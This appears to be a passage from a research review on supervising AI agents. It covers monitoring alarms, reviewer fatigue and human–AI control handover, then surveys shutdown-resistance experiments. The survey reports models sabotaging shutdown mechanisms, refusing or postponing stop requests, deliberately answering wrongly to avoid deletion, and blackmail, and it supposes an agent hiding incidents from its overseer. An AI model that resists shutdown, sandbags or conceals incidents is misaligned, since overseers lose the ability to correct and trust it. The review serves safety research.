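Overriding an agent more often can also eliminate the benefit. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) tested a controller that overrides a tool-using agent and hands back control after making the same choice several times in a row. On unfamiliar kinds of task, raising the required number of identical choices from two to five increased the override rate from 10% to 42% and reduced the average gain from 0.036 to −0.007.

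### Alarms with a guaranteed error rate

An overseer who checks often will eventually see a false alarm. If a monitor wrongly flags 5% of checks on a sound agent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 independent checks is 64%. Several recent methods limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole run by treating the evidence as a series of bets.

The overseer starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets at every step that the agent is faulty. The odds are such that, if the agent is sound, the stake does not grow on average. With the monitor from the earlier example, a flag multiplies the stake by 0.80/0.05 = 16, and a check without a flag multiplies it by 0.20/0.95 = 0.21. For a sound agent, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 16 + 0.95 × 0.21 = 1.

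By Ville's inequality, such a stake has at most a probability α of ever reaching 1/α. An overseer who stops the agent when the stake reaches 100 will stop at most 1% of sound agents. Two flags in a row bring the stake to 256 and stop the run, but after one clean check it takes three flags. As *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) explains, the bound covers the whole run, so the overseer can check every step without raising the false-alarm rate above 1%. *E-valuator* (2025) applies this kind of test to the scores of any program that judges an agent's progress, including when the odds have to be estimated from data.

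In *Learn then Bet*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) also learn what the monitor should look for, by combining simple conditions, such as repeated actions and tool errors, into readable rules. They learned the rules from 180 runs of a small coding agent and tested them on 120 others. The monitor stopped 29 of the 98 runs that would have failed and 3 of the 22 that would have succeeded, and saved 34% of the tokens (the units of text that a language model reads and writes).

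The success rate among the remaining runs rose from 18% to 22%, but the number of solved problems fell from 22 to 19. Whether this is an improvement depends on what the saved computation is worth. The false-alarm rate was 14%, but with only 22 successful runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 35%. Chen and colleagues set α to 1%, but they also allowed the monitor to misjudge up to 10% of the successful training runs, so their method did not limit false alarms to 1%. Their guarantee also requires future runs to resemble past ones, and they may not after a developer updates the agent.

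Even when a rate is guaranteed, the overseer must still choose it. *CURA* (2026) monitors agents that operate a computer. It adds up signs of trouble, subtracts a fixed allowance at each step and never lets the total fall below zero, so a long good record can't hide a recent change. The first four columns below show its results for three limits on false alarms. The last two are calculated from the earlier payoffs, b = 1 and L = 19, assuming that an alarm prevents the whole loss.

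| Limit on false alarms | Measured false alarms | Failures caught | Median steps left at the alarm | Gain per run if 1% are faulty | Gain per run if 10% are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 28% | 42 | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| 10% | 6.6% | 42% | 31 | 0.02 | 0.74 |
| 20% | 15.9% | 61% | 19 | −0.04 | 1.01 |

The strictest limit works best when faults are rare, and the loosest works best when they are common. The false-alarm rates were measured on the same successful runs used to set the alarm levels, so they could be higher on new runs.

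### How much a reviewer can check

Each check a person makes takes attention away from other checks. Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Stochastic Gap*, propose passing a decision to a person if the agent has too few past examples of the situation, the usual next step is unclear, or a lot of money is involved. They applied this rule to the records of 251,734 purchases at a multinational company. In their most detailed description of the process, only 1.7% of decisions had fewer than 50 past examples, but 12.5% had fewer than 1,000, so the choice of cut-off greatly affects the reviewers' workload.

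The expected cost of a purchase is the cost of automating every decision plus the extra cost of each one passed to a person. A purchase involves about 5.3 decisions. If an automated decision costs 0.01, a human one costs 1, and people handle 10% of them, the total is 0.58, of which 0.53 is for human decisions. Pal and Bhattacharya tested the rule with a simulated agent that copied the most common next step, and counted a decision as correct if it matched what the company had done. The results show how predictable the process is, but give little evidence of whether an agent could improve on it.

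These calculations assume that people review the thousandth case as carefully as the first. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who gets tired. The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a capacity of C reviews. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%. With C = 25, the reviewer has a 50% chance of catching a dangerous action that is 50th in the review order. If the system had not sent 15 of the earlier actions, all harmless, the chance would have been 80%.

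Turan simulated this reviewer on 125 actions by coding agents, scored for risk by a language model. The system sent every action above a chosen risk score to the reviewer:

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to review | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Missed if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Reviewing fewer actions was safer in all three cases. As Turan acknowledges, this follows from the assumed pattern of fatigue, which nobody has yet fitted to people reviewing agents. The safest share would differ for a reviewer who tired more slowly or a system that was better at recognising danger. The set also contained unusually many difficult cases, which helps explain why the safest shares are so large.

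The mechanism is plausible. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how repeated requests for approval make review reflexive, and how people who come to trust automated output stop forming their own view of the task. Both problems can develop unnoticed long before anything goes wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests moving reviewers between tasks and tracking whether they disagree with the agent less often as they tire. A falling rate of disagreement can also mean that the agent has improved, so overseers would need to audit past decisions to tell the difference.

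Reviewing less is not always an option. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calculates the smallest share of an agent's outputs that people must review to reach a required quality. If the agent is right with probability s, the reviewer catches a fraction c of its errors, and the target is a success rate of t, the share must be at least

(t − s) / ((1 − s)c).

If an agent is right 55% of the time, a reviewer catches 65% of its errors and the target accuracy is 80%, the reviewer has to check at least 85% of the outputs. If fatigue reduced the catch rate to 50%, the formula would give 111%, meaning that even checking every output would miss the target. The company would then have to improve the agent, add reviewers or lower the target.

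Azevedo also warns that good reviewers can hide a decline in an agent's accuracy. If the agent is right two thirds of the time and reviewers fix 70% of its errors, 90% of the delivered work is correct. If the agent's own accuracy then falls to 55%, the delivered accuracy falls only to 86.5%. An overseer should therefore update q using the agent's uncorrected work.

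## Handing control back and forth as incidents cluster

A sound agent can get into trouble when one mistake leads to the next. A coding agent that misreads a failing test may edit the wrong file, then misdiagnose the next problem because the output of that edit is misleading. Yan and colleagues model an overseer who runs a long project with such an agent. The AI system is cheaper than a reliable human controller, but it is prone to incidents that set off further incidents. The overseer decides when to hand the project to the AI and when to take it back, and can do both repeatedly.

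### A rate that jumps after each incident

The model has two types of incident. In a state incident, the AI forms or reports a false picture of the project. In an action incident, it proposes or takes an invalid action. Both follow a Hawkes process, named after the statistician Alan Hawkes, in which every incident raises the rate of later ones and this effect fades with time. In the simulations, the rate of incidents of type i is

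λᵢ = μᵢ + (1 − e) Σ Aᵢⱼ (1 + 2u)^(−3/2).

The sum runs over all past incidents, where j is the type of the past incident and u is the time since it happened. The background rate μ is 0.35 for state incidents and 0.25 for action incidents. The excitation A is 0.4 between incidents of the same type and 0.1 between different types. The checking effort e lies between 0 and 1, and a run lasts 8 units of time.

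Before the first incident, the combined rate is 0.6. If nobody is checking, one incident raises it to 1.1, and after 1.5 units the added rate has fallen from 0.5 to 0.06. Each incident directly causes 0.5 others on average, about half of them within those 1.5 units. Those incidents cause more in turn, so the average cluster eventually contains two incidents.

Checking reduces only the second term in this formula, so even with full effort a run has 4.8 incidents on average. It also suppresses the influence of past incidents without erasing it, so the rate jumps up again if the human hands control back too soon after a burst.

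### Project quality and the objective

Let X be the quality of the project. In the simulations it changes according to

dX = (a − 0.18X) dt + (0.16 + 0.04a) dW + (0.1 + 1.1L/(1 + L)) dW′ − M dN.

The productive action a, between 0 and 1, raises quality, which otherwise decays. W and W′ are independent sources of noise. W is the ordinary uncertainty of the work, and W′ comes from the AI and grows with the combined incident rate L. N is the number of state incidents, each of which lowers quality by a random amount M between 0.10 and 0.45.

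While in charge, the human chooses a and e. When the AI is in charge, e is 0.01, which represents automatic safeguards, and the AI chooses a by a fixed rule that ignores incidents. An action incident temporarily lowers the AI's choice of a by 0.35 to 0.85. That choice starts at about 0.30, so such an incident usually makes the AI stop working, which is much milder than deleting a database.

The overseer maximises the expected value of

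g(X_T) + ∫ [f(X) − C − (κ/2)ν²] dt − (η/2)[X]_T − χJ.

- g(X_T) is the value of the final quality, and f(X) is the value of quality along the way.
- C is the operating cost per unit of time, which is 3.25 + 0.75a² + 1.25e² under human control and 1.5 + a² under the AI.
- ν is the rate at which control changes hands. The overseer sets it between 0 and 4, and high rates cost more (κ = 0.3).
- J is the number of handovers, each of which costs χ = 0.2.
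- [X]_T is the quadratic variation, the sum of the squares of all the small movements in quality. With η = 50, it penalises a project that swings widely, even if it ends well.

The penalty on variation dominates the others. Even if no incident led to another, it would come to about 64 per run, while a final quality of 1.8 contributes only about 2.6. The overseer in these simulations is therefore mostly trying to keep the project steady, and an overseer who cared more about final quality might delegate quite differently.

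Full checking under human control costs about 3 more per unit of time than leaving the AI in charge. Right after a single incident, it reduces the variation penalty by 4.9 per unit of time, but this saving falls below the extra cost of 3 within about 0.2 time units. After three incidents in quick succession, the saving starts at 11.3 and stays above 3 for about one time unit. Counting only this saving, taking control and later handing it back is worth the two handover fees after three such incidents but not after one.

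### Does incident history predict errors?

Yan and colleagues chose the simulation's parameters, but they also tested on real logs whether past errors help to predict later ones. Their main source was a public dataset of 635,886 coding-agent sessions on GitHub, nearly all by one agent, which Richards, Horikawa and colleagues (2026) describe in *AgentLogs*. They kept 163 sessions from five repositories for which they could reconstruct the complete sequence of errors. In one session, the agent tried to read a script from the wrong path 5.3 minutes after the start. Three minutes later, it reported that a setup step was missing, although it had already seen the code for that step.

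They fitted a Hawkes-type model to 85 sessions and tested it on the other 78. The comparison model used the same background information but did not use past errors. The Hawkes model's log-likelihood was 15.3 nats (units of natural logarithm) higher, with a 90% interval from 6.1 to 25.2. Of this gain, 10.0 nats came from predicting when errors happen (3.0 to 17.6) and the rest from predicting their type. A timing gain of 10.0 nats over 52 test errors means the model gave the observed times about 21% more probability per error.

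The evidence is weaker than it looks from the interval alone. Only 23 of the test errors came after another error in the same session, and 49 of the 78 sessions had no errors at all. An earlier split with 26 test sessions gave a timing gain of 1.9, with a 95% interval from −2.1 to 6.5. Yan and colleagues then enlarged the test set by adding 52 sessions they had used for training, after exploring various settings on the data. They describe the result as exploratory.

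The second source was 950 benchmark runs by 12 models, in scenarios where the agent's goal conflicts with its constraints. The errors were technical failures, such as a tool call without a required argument, and time was measured in decisions instead of minutes. The gain on held-out data was 4.2 nats per 1,000 decisions (90% interval 1.9 to 7.0). The fitted coefficients imply that a failure raises the chance of another at the next decision from about 3% to 10%.

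One error can predict another without causing it, because errors also cluster when some tasks are harder than others. Suppose half of all tasks have a 20% chance of error at every step and the other half 1%, and that no error affects any other. An error is then about twice as likely after an error (19%) as after a correct step (9.5%). Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that differences between tasks can also make a constant failure rate appear to fall during a task.

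Agents can be much more likely to make an error right after another error. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, had people label the individual steps of agents' runs. In software engineering, 3.0% of the steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of those that followed a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

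An experiment found a much smaller causal effect. Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Failure*, inserted failed actions and their error messages into an agent's history without changing its simulated household or the number of actions it had left. This lowered the success rate by 1.9 to 3.8 percentage points more than inserting neutral text of the same length. The experiment probably understates the effect of real errors, which can also damage the project.

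Excitation may also differ between models. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) put wrong earlier steps into models' contexts. According to Yan and colleagues, accuracy on later steps fell for models of every size tested, but not for versions that reason before answering. An overseer therefore can't assume that an excitation estimate for one agent holds for another.

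### A policy with fading memories

The incident rate depends on the time of every past incident, so the full history is awkward to use as a state. Yan and colleagues summarise it with exponential filters, a method that Bielecki, Mastrolia and Yan (2026) developed in *Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning for Controlled Hawkes Jump-Diffusions*. A filter rises by 1 at each incident and then decays at a fixed rate β. If incidents happened 1 and 3 units ago, a slow filter with β = 0.25 is at 1.25 and a fast one with β = 5 is at 0.01. Together, the filters record roughly how many incidents have happened and how recently.

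With the filters included in the state, the problem is approximately Markov and has a Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation. Under the paper's assumptions, the approximate problem's optimal value converges to that of the true problem as the filters reproduce the memory more closely. The simulations use 20 decay rates for each of the two types of incident, or 40 filters in all.

The learning method, Hawkes-PPO, adds these filters to PPO, a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. The policy also sees the time, the project's quality, who is in charge, the incident counts and, while the AI is in charge, the AI's proposed action. It does not know the true incident rates. Yan and colleagues compared it with fixed control and with a near-full-information benchmark that knows the model's parameters and the current error in the AI's recommendations:

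| Method | Objective from an AI start | Objective from a human start |
|---|---|---|
| Near-full-information benchmark | −93.3 | −94.2 |
| Hawkes-PPO | −93.6 | −94.7 |
| PPO without filters | −95.0 | −97.2 |
| AI alone | −98.1 | n/a |
| Human alone | n/a | −96.0 |

When the AI starts in control, Hawkes-PPO closes 93% of the gap between the AI alone and the benchmark. When the human starts in control, it closes 75% of the gap between the human alone and the benchmark, while PPO without filters does worse than a human who never delegates.

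It's less clear that the filters caused the improvement. They did not help the two other standard algorithms tested. SAC, for example, scored −94.8 without filters and −95.8 with them when the AI started in control. Yan and colleagues also report only one training run per method, and their intervals of about ±0.25 reflect only variation across the 4,096 test runs. Some of the 1.4-point gap between PPO with and without filters could therefore be due to chance in training.

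### How long the human stays in charge

Yan and colleagues then trained separate policies for different levels of excitation, human cost and handover fee:

| Setting | Human control, AI start | Human control, human start | Incidents per run, AI start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 46.4% | 58.4% | 5.40 |
| Excitation × 0.5 | 0.9% | 5.3% | 5.59 |
| Excitation × 1.5 | 73.6% | 98.1% | 5.13 |
| Fixed human cost × 0.75 | 76.0% | 99.6% | 5.05 |
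| Fixed human cost × 1.25 | 13.7% | 19.1% | 6.20 |
| Handover fee × 0.5 | 45.4% | 58.1% | 5.44 |
| Handover fee × 2 | 43.0% | 82.5% | 5.53 |

Incidents are rarer at high excitation than at low, because the human is in charge for much longer. A low incident count therefore doesn't show that an AI system is safe to leave alone.

The cost of human control matters about as much as excitation. Raising that cost by a quarter reduces human control from 46.4% to 13.7% of the run and increases the chance of a burst of at least three incidents within one unit of time from 46% to 57%.

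A higher handover fee makes whoever starts in control more likely to keep it. When the human starts in control, doubling the fee reduces handovers from 2.0 to 0.7 per run, and the human keeps control for longer. With the fee halved, the trained policies made slightly fewer handovers, although a lower fee should lead to more. This suggests that small differences between rows are noise from training.

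The right share of human control thus depends on an excitation level that nobody has measured well. In the simulation, each incident directly causes an average of 0.5 others at baseline and 0.25 at the low setting. The coefficients fitted to the benchmark runs add up to about 0.17 further failures per failure, if each decision involves one tool call. Yan and colleagues warn against reading the coefficients this way, and technical failures are only one kind of incident. But if the low figure were right, the learned policy would leave the AI in charge almost all the time.

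### Does checking work?

The data analysis covers only whether errors cluster. Yan and colleagues assume the factor (1 − e), which lets full effort cancel all excitation. The closest support they cite is a study in which outside feedback, including feedback from people, helped models repair code. If full effort removed only half of the excitation, the saving right after three incidents would fall from 11.3 to 4.5 per unit of time, and many takeovers would no longer be worthwhile.

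The model also assumes that the human never tires. A reviewer like Turan's, who misses more as reviews accumulate, would be a poor fit for the settings where the human keeps control for nearly the whole run.

Another assumption is that the AI's policy is fixed. An agent that benefited from staying in control would have a motive to prevent incidents from being recorded.

### Why a switching rate is not an emergency stop

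The overseer does not decide the moment of a handover, only how likely one is at each moment. For the benchmark policy, the best rate is

ν = (G − 0.2)/0.3, kept between 0 and 4,

where G is how much more the project is worth under the other controller. If G is 0.5, the rate is 1 and the average wait is one unit of time. Once G reaches 1.4, the rate is 4 and cannot rise further, however urgent the takeover. The average wait is then 0.25 units, and there is a 1.8% chance that the AI is still in charge after a full unit. If a run were an eight-hour working day, the human would wait 15 minutes on average, and sometimes more than an hour.

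Rates suit the learning algorithm because it can adjust them gradually, but an overseer who sees an agent start deleting files needs a separate switch that acts immediately. Yan and colleagues regard permissions and separate environments as the first line of defence, and adaptive supervision as a way to handle the remaining decisions.

*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) switches control when the cost advantage of human control crosses a threshold, rather than at freely chosen rates. The threshold for a human override is inversely proportional to the human's propensity to override, so an inattentive human takes over only when the advantage is large. This model takes the human's attention as given, whereas Yan and colleagues let the human choose how much effort to put into checking while in charge.

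### Incidents that nobody notices at once

Hawkes-PPO updates its filters when an incident happens. The labels in the coding data partly relied on evidence that appeared only later, so an overseer watching those sessions live could not always have recognized an incident in time to make the same update. In the runs Rahman and colleagues studied, 84.1% of the failures ended on a step that looked correct, and the best of six AI judges found the first mistake in less than a third of runs.

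Errors can take a long time to show. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model trace the origin of the error in 95 failed runs. The median delay between the origin and the visible symptom was 67% of the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A monitor that read this evidence could therefore shorten the delay considerably.

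In the simulation, a delay of 67% of the run is about 5.4 units. By then, about 71% of the incidents that the first one would directly cause have already happened. If the filters treated the late report as a new incident, the policy would respond to a rise of 0.5 in the combined rate when only about 0.01 of that rise was left, so it would take over after most of the danger had passed.

An overseer who learned when the error occurred could enter it in the filters with its true age. But a quiet period would no longer mean that nothing had gone wrong. The overseer would need a belief state covering incidents that had happened but not yet been detected, and might have to take control to find out whether there were any.

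Waiting also gives agents time to correct their own errors, a benefit the model leaves out. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found that agents recovered from 725 of 1,403 errors without help. The median recovery took two steps in desktop tasks and three in web tasks, though the longest took 78. Agents that recovered from all their errors completed 60% of their tasks, compared with 18% for those that recovered from only some. In Yan and colleagues' model, an incident's influence fades at the same speed whether or not the agent has fixed the error. An overseer who could recognise recoveries would do better to drop corrected errors from the filters at once and keep the uncorrected ones.

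## What tests of AI models show about the assumptions

Most of the models of resistance describe an optimal agent. It has a stable objective, foresees what it would lose in a shutdown, accounts for how likely a shutdown is, and never gives up more to avoid one than it would lose. Trained language models may have none of these properties. Since 2025, several groups have tested how language models behave when somebody is about to stop them.

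### Shutdown before the task is finished

In *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) gave models a series of simple problems and warned them that their computer might shut down before they had finished. The models could interfere with the shutdown mechanism. Over more than 100,000 trials, several of the 13 models sometimes did so, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The highest rate of interference was 97%, despite an explicit instruction not to interfere.

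How often models interfered with shutdown depended heavily on the instructions. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that stronger instructions to allow shutdown reduced interference in most models but did not end it. Telling a model that it would never run again modestly increased interference in models that already interfered. Models also obeyed the instruction to allow shutdown less often when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing rules, than when it was in the user's message.

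These results suggest at least one step of foresight, since the models acted on a warning. They fit a stable objective less well. The simple worker's choice depends on its reward, its discount factor, the shutdown probability and the cost of escape, and moving a sentence from one message to another changes none of these. If the instructions define the model's objective, then new wording creates a new objective, but a result for one prompt is then weak evidence about the next. The models also gave up very little by interfering, so the experiment can't show how much they would have given up to keep running.

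### Shutdown requests in ordinary work

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) turns recordings of ordinary work into shutdown tests. The researchers cut a recording at a random point, insert a shutdown request and show the result to a model as its own history. The model can stop, postpone or refuse, and it can first check a digital signature showing that the request comes from the authorised operator. Postponing, refusing or carrying on with the task counts as non-compliance. The researchers block all task commands, so the tests record what the model tries to do next.

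The tests covered seven models and used 50 recordings from each of three sources: SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (real developers' sessions with a coding agent). Each model received six versions of the request at ten positions in each recording, for a total of 63,000 tests. Models failed to comply most often in the command-line tasks, at 3.6% of tests, compared with 1.4% for the developers' sessions and 0.8% for the software repairs.

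The last two columns below come from smaller experiments without the signature check. For the last column, the researchers hid a shutdown request in a file or query result that the agent read during its task, so the right response was to ignore it.

| Model | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat | Terminal-Bench, no check | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
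| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.03% | 0.3% | 0% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Qwen's rate was 13 times as high on Terminal-Bench as on SWE-bench, so a developer can't measure how readily a model stops in one setting and assume the result holds in another. The interfaces and scoring rules also varied, which may explain some of the difference.

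A model can fail to stop without being scored as non-compliant. Fable 5 gave no non-compliant replies on Terminal-Bench, but it stopped in only 93.9% of tests. In the rest, its reply neither stopped nor continued the task. DeepSeek stopped in 71.5%. The scoring can also overstate resistance. On SWE-chat, nearly half of the non-compliant replies to a plain "stop now" agreed to stop but used the command for postponing. Qwen's 18% non-compliance with that request may therefore partly reflect confusion about the commands.

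The theory predicts that an agent's resistance changes with the timing of the request, in a direction that depends on how the agent is rewarded. An agent with γ = 0.99 that earns 100 only when it finishes its task should resist more towards the end, because the rest of its run is worth about 61 with 50 steps to go and 95 with five to go. If it instead earns 1 per step until a deadline, it should resist less towards the end, because it has about 40 to lose with 50 steps left and only 5 with five left. On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3% in the first tenth of the recording to 1.2% in the last, as predicted for an agent rewarded only for finishing. On SWE-chat it stayed level. On Terminal-Bench it peaked near the middle and then fell, but Qwen's decline from 21.6% to 2.9% came mostly from fewer replies calling the request suspicious, which has little to do with the value of the remaining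 work.

ShutdownMod tests only whether a model obeys a request it has already received. As Biyani and colleagues point out, an agent that manipulated its operator into never sending one would get a perfect score. The test therefore gives evidence about the first of the 2015 conditions but not the second, which concerns preventing the button press.

### Decisions left to the agent

In tests by Zhang and colleagues, a simulated person gave an agent a decision about itself, such as whether to accept deletion, hand its work to a replacement or report its own fault. The agent had learned from its tools how the decision would affect it. The researchers defined self-preservation as any attempt to prevent, delay or reverse the outcome the person needed, including protests that ended in compliance. In 6,944 episodes with 15 models, agents showed self-preservation 26.4% of the time, and in 70% of those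 cases the needed outcome did not happen.

Rates in SurvAIval ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had defied at most 1.1% of signed shutdown requests in ShutdownMod. The two tests differ in many ways, but one likely reason for the gap is that the agent receives an order in ShutdownMod and makes its own choice in SurvAIval. An agent that cared only about continuing to run would resist in both.

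Other models of oversight encourage some of the behaviour that Zhang and colleagues count as self-preservation. Claude Haiku 5.5 had a self-preservation rate of 61%, but in 43% of those cases it handed the decision back to the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues would call this deferring. Zhang and colleagues count it as delay because the person had already delegated the decision, though they acknowledge that deferring can be reasonable.

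### A drive to finish or a drive to survive

A model may resist shutdown because training has given it a strong tendency to finish tasks, because its instructions are ambiguous, because it imitates stories about AI, or because it has learned to protect itself. Most shutdown tests can't distinguish these explanations, since all four can produce the same behaviour. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) therefore treats a choice to keep running as a response within its test, not as evidence of a motive.

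In an older experiment, reported in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), agents in a simulated world were told to fetch treasure from across a lethal zone. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always followed the instruction, while GPT-4o and three other models followed it only a third of the time. The first three models' behavior is consistent with a drive to finish the task, and the others' is more consistent with a drive to survive.

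Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of scenarios that differ only in who a decision would harm. In some pairs, agents behaved very differently when the decision would harm them. They deliberately gave wrong answers on a knowledge test in 24% of episodes when a high score would lead to their deletion, compared with 5% when it would not. This is also some of the best evidence of foresight, because the agents had to connect their answers to a later event, although the scenario told them about the connection.

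Other pairs of tests suggest that agents resist because of the task or other people. A coding agent asked to uninstall itself and delete its memory showed self-preservation in 10% of episodes, but in 54% when the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. Agents also objected at least as often when a cost cut would remove an ordinary tool (64%) as when it would remove the agent itself (51%).

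The researchers also lowered the stakes by replacing permanent deletion with a restricted mode. The share of episodes in which agents showed self-preservation and the outcome did not happen fell from 24% to 12%. This drop alone does not demonstrate a drive to survive, because a restricted agent can still do some work, so the simple worker would also give up less to avoid restriction. The agents' stated reasons are more informative. Self-preservation that cited the agent's own fate fell from 10% of episodes to 3%, while self-preservation that cited the task stayed at 12%. Making the work less likely to fail without the agent roughly halved the cases that cited the task and did not change those that cited the agent's fate. Stated reasons may not be the real ones, but we would expect both kinds of cases to change together if a single motive explained them.

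Both motives may therefore exist, in proportions that vary by model. Lowering the stakes cut the blocking rate by 39 percentage points for Claude Haiku 5.5, while none of the eight changes the researchers tried had much effect on the rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Evidence from other studies is also mixed. Zhang and colleagues report that a threat of deletion increased scheming by Gemini 3 Pro under one modified prompt. They also report that *Instrumental Choices* (2026) found no clear effect of a termination notice on how often agents took rule-breaking shortcuts.

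### Ambiguity and imitation

In 2025, Rajamanoharan and Nanda suggested that apparent shutdown resistance may reflect ambiguous instructions. Instructions to finish a task and to allow shutdown may not make clear which takes priority. ShutdownMod tests a related ambiguity about who sent the shutdown request. Adding a signature check reduced non-compliance on Terminal-Bench from 23% to zero for Fable 5 and from 29% to 4% for Kimi. The check came with detailed instructions on how to respond to a shutdown request, so the signature may not explain all of the reduction.

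Ambiguity about the sender does not explain every case. According to Biyani and colleagues' figures, models failed to comply about 300 times after the system had confirmed the signature. That is only about 0.5% of all tests, but the requests were clear and the models had no obvious reason to doubt them. When models gave reasons for not complying, they often said that the task came first or was nearly finished. In all three settings, non-compliance was lowest when the request said that the task had been cancelled, as one would expect if models had a drive to finish their tasks. The requests also differed in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

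Imitation is harder to test because it concerns the text a model was trained on. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes Anthropic as tracing Claude's use of blackmail in earlier tests to internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports a competing suggestion from Palisade Research, where Schlatter and colleagues ran their experiments. Palisade's researchers think reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding may contribute, since it rewards models for reaching a solution. To separate the two explanations, a developer would have to vary the training text and the reinforcement learning independently, then run the same shutdown tests. The details of training matter because Langlois and Everitt's small agents responded differently to overrides under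 different learning algorithms, even with the same rewards.

Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. *The Law of Stop* (2026) lists this as a limitation of such studies, along with stylised dilemmas and the lack of real-world base rates. ShutdownMod reduces this problem somewhat by using recordings of real developers. Two AI judges rated these recordings 79% likely to be evaluations on average, close to the 81% they gave real deployment transcripts, while the benchmark recordings scored about 95% or more. In SurvAIval, telling agents they were in an evaluation reduced self-preservation only from 68% to 60%.

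### Costs and probabilities

In *The Pushback Paradox*, Bühler, Exler and colleagues (2026) tested whether models follow an instruction that reduces their payoff. In one task, they told a model to take one imaginary marshmallow immediately, although waiting would bring two. In the other, they told it to wait for three, although not waiting would bring a total of 15. Seven of twelve models mostly followed both instructions. Only Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5-mini maximised the payoff in almost every trial, as the agents in most formal models would.

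The researchers conclude that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 accept being stopped without being exploitable, because the models refused the first instruction and followed the second. But both models waited in every trial of both tasks, as would a model that simply prefers waiting. When told to wait, Opus 4.6 did so in 5% of trials and Opus 4.7 in 100%, so a result about how a model weighs instructions against payoffs may not hold for the next release.

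SurvAIval provides indirect evidence on the cost of resisting. When the needed outcome required the agent to act, the agent could block it by doing nothing, and did so in 82% of self-preservation cases. When the outcome would happen unless the agent interfered, the agent did so in fewer than half. Agents may treat interference as costly, or they may just tend not to take steps that nobody asked for.

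None of these experiments varies the probability of shutdown while holding everything else fixed, although that probability is central to the theory. SurvAIval comes closest by varying whether anyone will review the agent's conduct. This had no significant effect on how often agents blocked the outcome, although the deterrence models predict that it should. Cullen and colleagues do state probabilities in their written prompts, and the models' answers fit a noisy version of reward maximisation.

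### The competing-hazards model

A percentage from a single test does not tell an overseer what will happen over a long run. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, models a run as a series of attempts, up to a budget of K. Each attempt can end the run in one of three ways: the agent completes the task with probability s, stops safely with probability g, or has an effect outside its permitted scope, called an escape, with probability e. Otherwise the run continues. With constant probabilities and h = s + g + e, the chance of an escape within K attempts is

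F(K) = (e/h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K].

For example, if the chance of an escape is 2% per attempt:

| Situation | s | g | Escape within 10 attempts | Escape with no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task is possible | 5% | 3% | 13% | 20% |
| The task is impossible | 0 | 3% | 16% | 40% |
| The task is impossible and the agent never stops | 0 | 0 | 18% | 100% |

Safe stopping makes little difference in a short run but a large difference in a long one. To keep the chance of an escape below 10% in the first case, an operator could allow at most six attempts. The probabilities are unlikely to be constant in practice, since incidents cluster, but a more general version of the formula lets them vary between attempts.

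The control model also splits the escape probability into two factors, e = a × b, where a is the chance that the agent tries something out of scope and b is the chance that the environment lets it succeed. Bouke cites a study in which an AI model attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and succeeded in 41%, so counting only successes would have missed half of the runs with attempts. What an agent tries depends on what the environment offers and has already blocked, so the split does not cleanly divide responsibility between agent and environment.

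To estimate these quantities, researchers need a record of every attempt, with attempts defined the same way throughout. The record must separate safe stops from failures and, unless the experimenters control b, blocked attempts from successful ones. Researchers must fix the budget in advance, so that runs that reach it count as unfinished rather than failed. They should also say whether the agent knew its budget, because an agent that knows may behave differently under a different budget.

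Bouke checked 102 published evaluations and found none that met all of these conditions. Only 20 recorded both safe stopping and out-of-scope effects or rule violations as full outcomes, and 79 did not distinguish running out of budget from failing. Schlatter and colleagues' test came closer than most because its records can be used to estimate the probabilities of safe stopping and escape, though not of completion.

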